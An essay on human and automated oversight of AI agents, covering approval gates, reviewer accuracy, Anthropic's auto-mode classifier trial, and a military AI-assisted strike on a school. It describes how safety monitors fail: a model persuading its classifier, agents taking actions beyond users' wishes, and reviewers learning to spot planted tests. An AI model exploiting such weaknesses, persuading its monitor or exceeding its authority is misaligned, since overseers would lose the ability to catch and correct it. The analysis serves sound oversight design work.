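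The Decoder describes a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, in which new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. Users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

They seem to have moved from a gate, where they approve every command, to what Baum and Laux call a switch, where they watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This may be a better use of attention for a programmer who can undo a bad edit. It would suit an accounts agent less well, because an interruption two seconds after a payment is too late.

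### Understanding

Some work is much easier to check than to do. A director might never find a duplicate among 5,000 invoices, but she can confirm it in a minute once the agent shows her two with the same number. A plan to reorganise the company's subsidiaries is harder to check. She can verify the arithmetic, but judging whether the tax authority will accept the plan requires the expertise she was relying on the agent to supply.

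Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes a similar difficulty with algorithms that predict better than the people overseeing them. An overseer can improve on the algorithm's decisions only by catching its errors, and her judgement is a poor guide to those errors if it is usually less reliable than the algorithm.

Suppose 95 of every 100 payments that the accounts agent proposes are sound, and the director correctly judges 80% of the sound payments and 80% of the bad ones. She will refuse 23 of the 100, of which 19 are sound and four are bad, so 83% of her refusals are wrong. If she notices this, she may reasonably start deferring to the agent, and requiring her approval will then no longer stop bad payments.

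Whether the reviewer should defer to the agent depends on what each mistake costs. If holding up a sound payment costs $100 and a bad payment loses $10,000, her refusals cost $1,900 and save $40,000, so the company should want her to keep objecting even though she is usually wrong. If a bad payment loses only $300, her refusals save $1,200, less than they cost. A reviewer who knows less than the agent is still useful where a wrong approval does far more damage than a wrong refusal.

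Schulman's quiz relies on explanations to close the gap in knowledge, but the experiments that Green reviews give little reason to think that explanations help people oversee an algorithm. Those experiments predate today's agents, which can answer a reviewer's questions but can also write a more persuasive case for a bad action.

Anthropic's designers worried about persuasion even when the reviewer was another AI model, a classifier. They hid Claude's own messages from the classifier so that Claude couldn't talk it into a bad decision, and they also hid the output of Claude's tools. When they put both back, the classifier did worse on their test of actions that went beyond the user's wishes. Nobody has shown that people would react the same way, but a finance director could take a similar precaution by looking at the contract and the bank details before reading an AI agent's reasons for paying.

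The evidence is better for letting an AI system make the decision than for having it advise a person. Anthropic's trial compared the classifier with people working alone, and did not test people who could see the classifier's verdict. Because of automation bias, such people would probably follow it most of the time. Their decisions would improve when the classifier was right, but they would catch few of its mistakes and might feel more confident in the wrong decisions that resulted.

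### Blame without control

Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't provide the required oversight, and that the policies do harm as a result. An agency can defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the official who checks its output. When the algorithm causes harm, the blame falls on that official instead of on the agency that adopted it or the company that sold it.

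The same thing could happen in the accounts office. If the director has 30 seconds for each payment and one turns out to be fraudulent, the record will show that she approved it. The agent's developer can say that a human made the decision, and so can the executives who gave her 1,000 payments a day to review.

Before an agency used an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to give evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the decision and approve or reject it. Article 14 requires only that designers help overseers stay aware of automation bias, which doesn't give a reviewer more time or knowledge.

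Green's argument is strongest against human approval that nobody has tested. It is weaker against a bank that holds large transfers for a signature and knows from its own records how many frauds this stops. Green was also writing about algorithms that advise officials, whereas an AI agent acts on its own unless something stops it, so removing a poor reviewer may leave no check at all.

### Sign-off in the Iran war

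The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data and suggests targets. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Anthropic's Claude provided an extra layer of reasoning within Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a target that the AI has detected, compares the available weapons by distance and time to strike, and orders the attack.

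American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds. Each review could take longer than that, because many people work at once and the military picks some targets long in advance. Tech Brew reports that about 20 people did target identification that had needed 2,000 analysts in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 had each worked twelve hours on nothing else, they would have had about 14 minutes per target. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small".

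On the first day, missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Several news organisations have cited US officials who confirmed American involvement, but by 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation. Most public information about the cause therefore comes from unnamed officials, whose accounts differ.

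In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human analysts. The school stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound that had probably been on an American target list for years. Analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, and public information about the school. Albergotti suggests that AI might have prevented the strike, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. The Decoder describes a Los Angeles Times report that also found failures in the military's targeting databases.

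In September, a Bloomberg investigation reported a larger role for AI. Torpey (2026) writes in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* that officials involved in the Pentagon's review described a series of preventable failures, including relying too much on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). The retired general David Petraeus also believes a human made the final call (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*,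 2026).

Both accounts are consistent with a human making the final decision, so that fact does little to settle who or what was at fault. Both accounts could also be true. Analysts may have left an old error in the database, Maven may have passed it on, and a reviewer may have trusted the recommendation because it came from a system that combined so many sources. On Albergotti's account, a careful reviewer with plenty of time could still have approved the strike, because her information was out of date. More attention would not have helped her unless she also had a source that didn't depend on the same database.

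The military may not be able to find out how often this happens. In March a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

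### Designing a better gate

The most obvious improvement is to ask people less often and about more important things. In auto mode, when the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer method. Manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own code but personally checks each review Claude writes of a colleague's work.

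Asking reviewers for approval less often won't be enough by itself, because the testers in Anthropic's trial missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The content of the request may matter more. A programmer can understand a plan in ordinary language more easily than a line of code, which may partly explain why users reject plans so much more often. A company could ask its director to approve a plan for the month's payments instead of each payment, and use software to stop any payment that departs from the plan.

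A delay before an irreversible action gives people time to discover a mistake. For example, holding the first payment to a new bank account for a day does little harm and lets someone phone the supplier to check. But a delay helps only if someone uses it to look for new information. According to Albergotti, human reviewers normally recheck targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they did so at Minab, the recheck didn't prevent the strike on the school.

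A commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, recommends that militaries make the human judgement earlier, when people have full information and no time pressure. That would help with targets that stay the same. But at Minab the early judgement seems to have been the problem, because the site changed after the military listed it. An early approval therefore needs an expiry date, or a fresh check of the facts just before anyone acts on it.

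A second approver can help a great deal if the two make different mistakes. If each independently catches 80% of harmful actions, the number that go ahead each day falls from two to 0.4, for about twice the labour. If the second approver trusts the first and approves without checking, the number stays at two.

Anthropic's trial suggests that people's mistakes overlap with the classifier's. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People would have refused about 16 of those if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, but they refused only six. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. A company that wants a second approver to be useful should give the two different information, such as the contract for one and the bank's records for the other. It should also hide each one's decision from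 the other until both have decided.

Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, has since tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Some targeting experts also want software to compare targets with public maps and send any anomalies to a person. Such a check could catch another school that was missing from the military's database but appeared on a map. It would be much less useful if the software used the same outdated records as the system it was checking.

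A company can find out how good its reviewers are by planting test cases, as Anthropic did in its trial. If it slips ten harmless imitations of bad payments into each day's requests, it will have 200 results after 20 working days. A reviewer who catches 160 of the 200 imitations has a catch rate of about 80%, give or take six percentage points. The company could limit the agent's authority if the rate fell too low. Green wants agencies to produce this sort of evidence before they rely on human oversight. The tests would also show whether a second approver raised the catch rate.

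The trial shows that planted cases can measure reviewers' attention, but not that they improve it. Reviewers may also learn to spot the tests. Whoever writes a test has to know the right answer, so planted cases can't show whether a reviewer would recognise a harmful plan that nobody in the company can understand.
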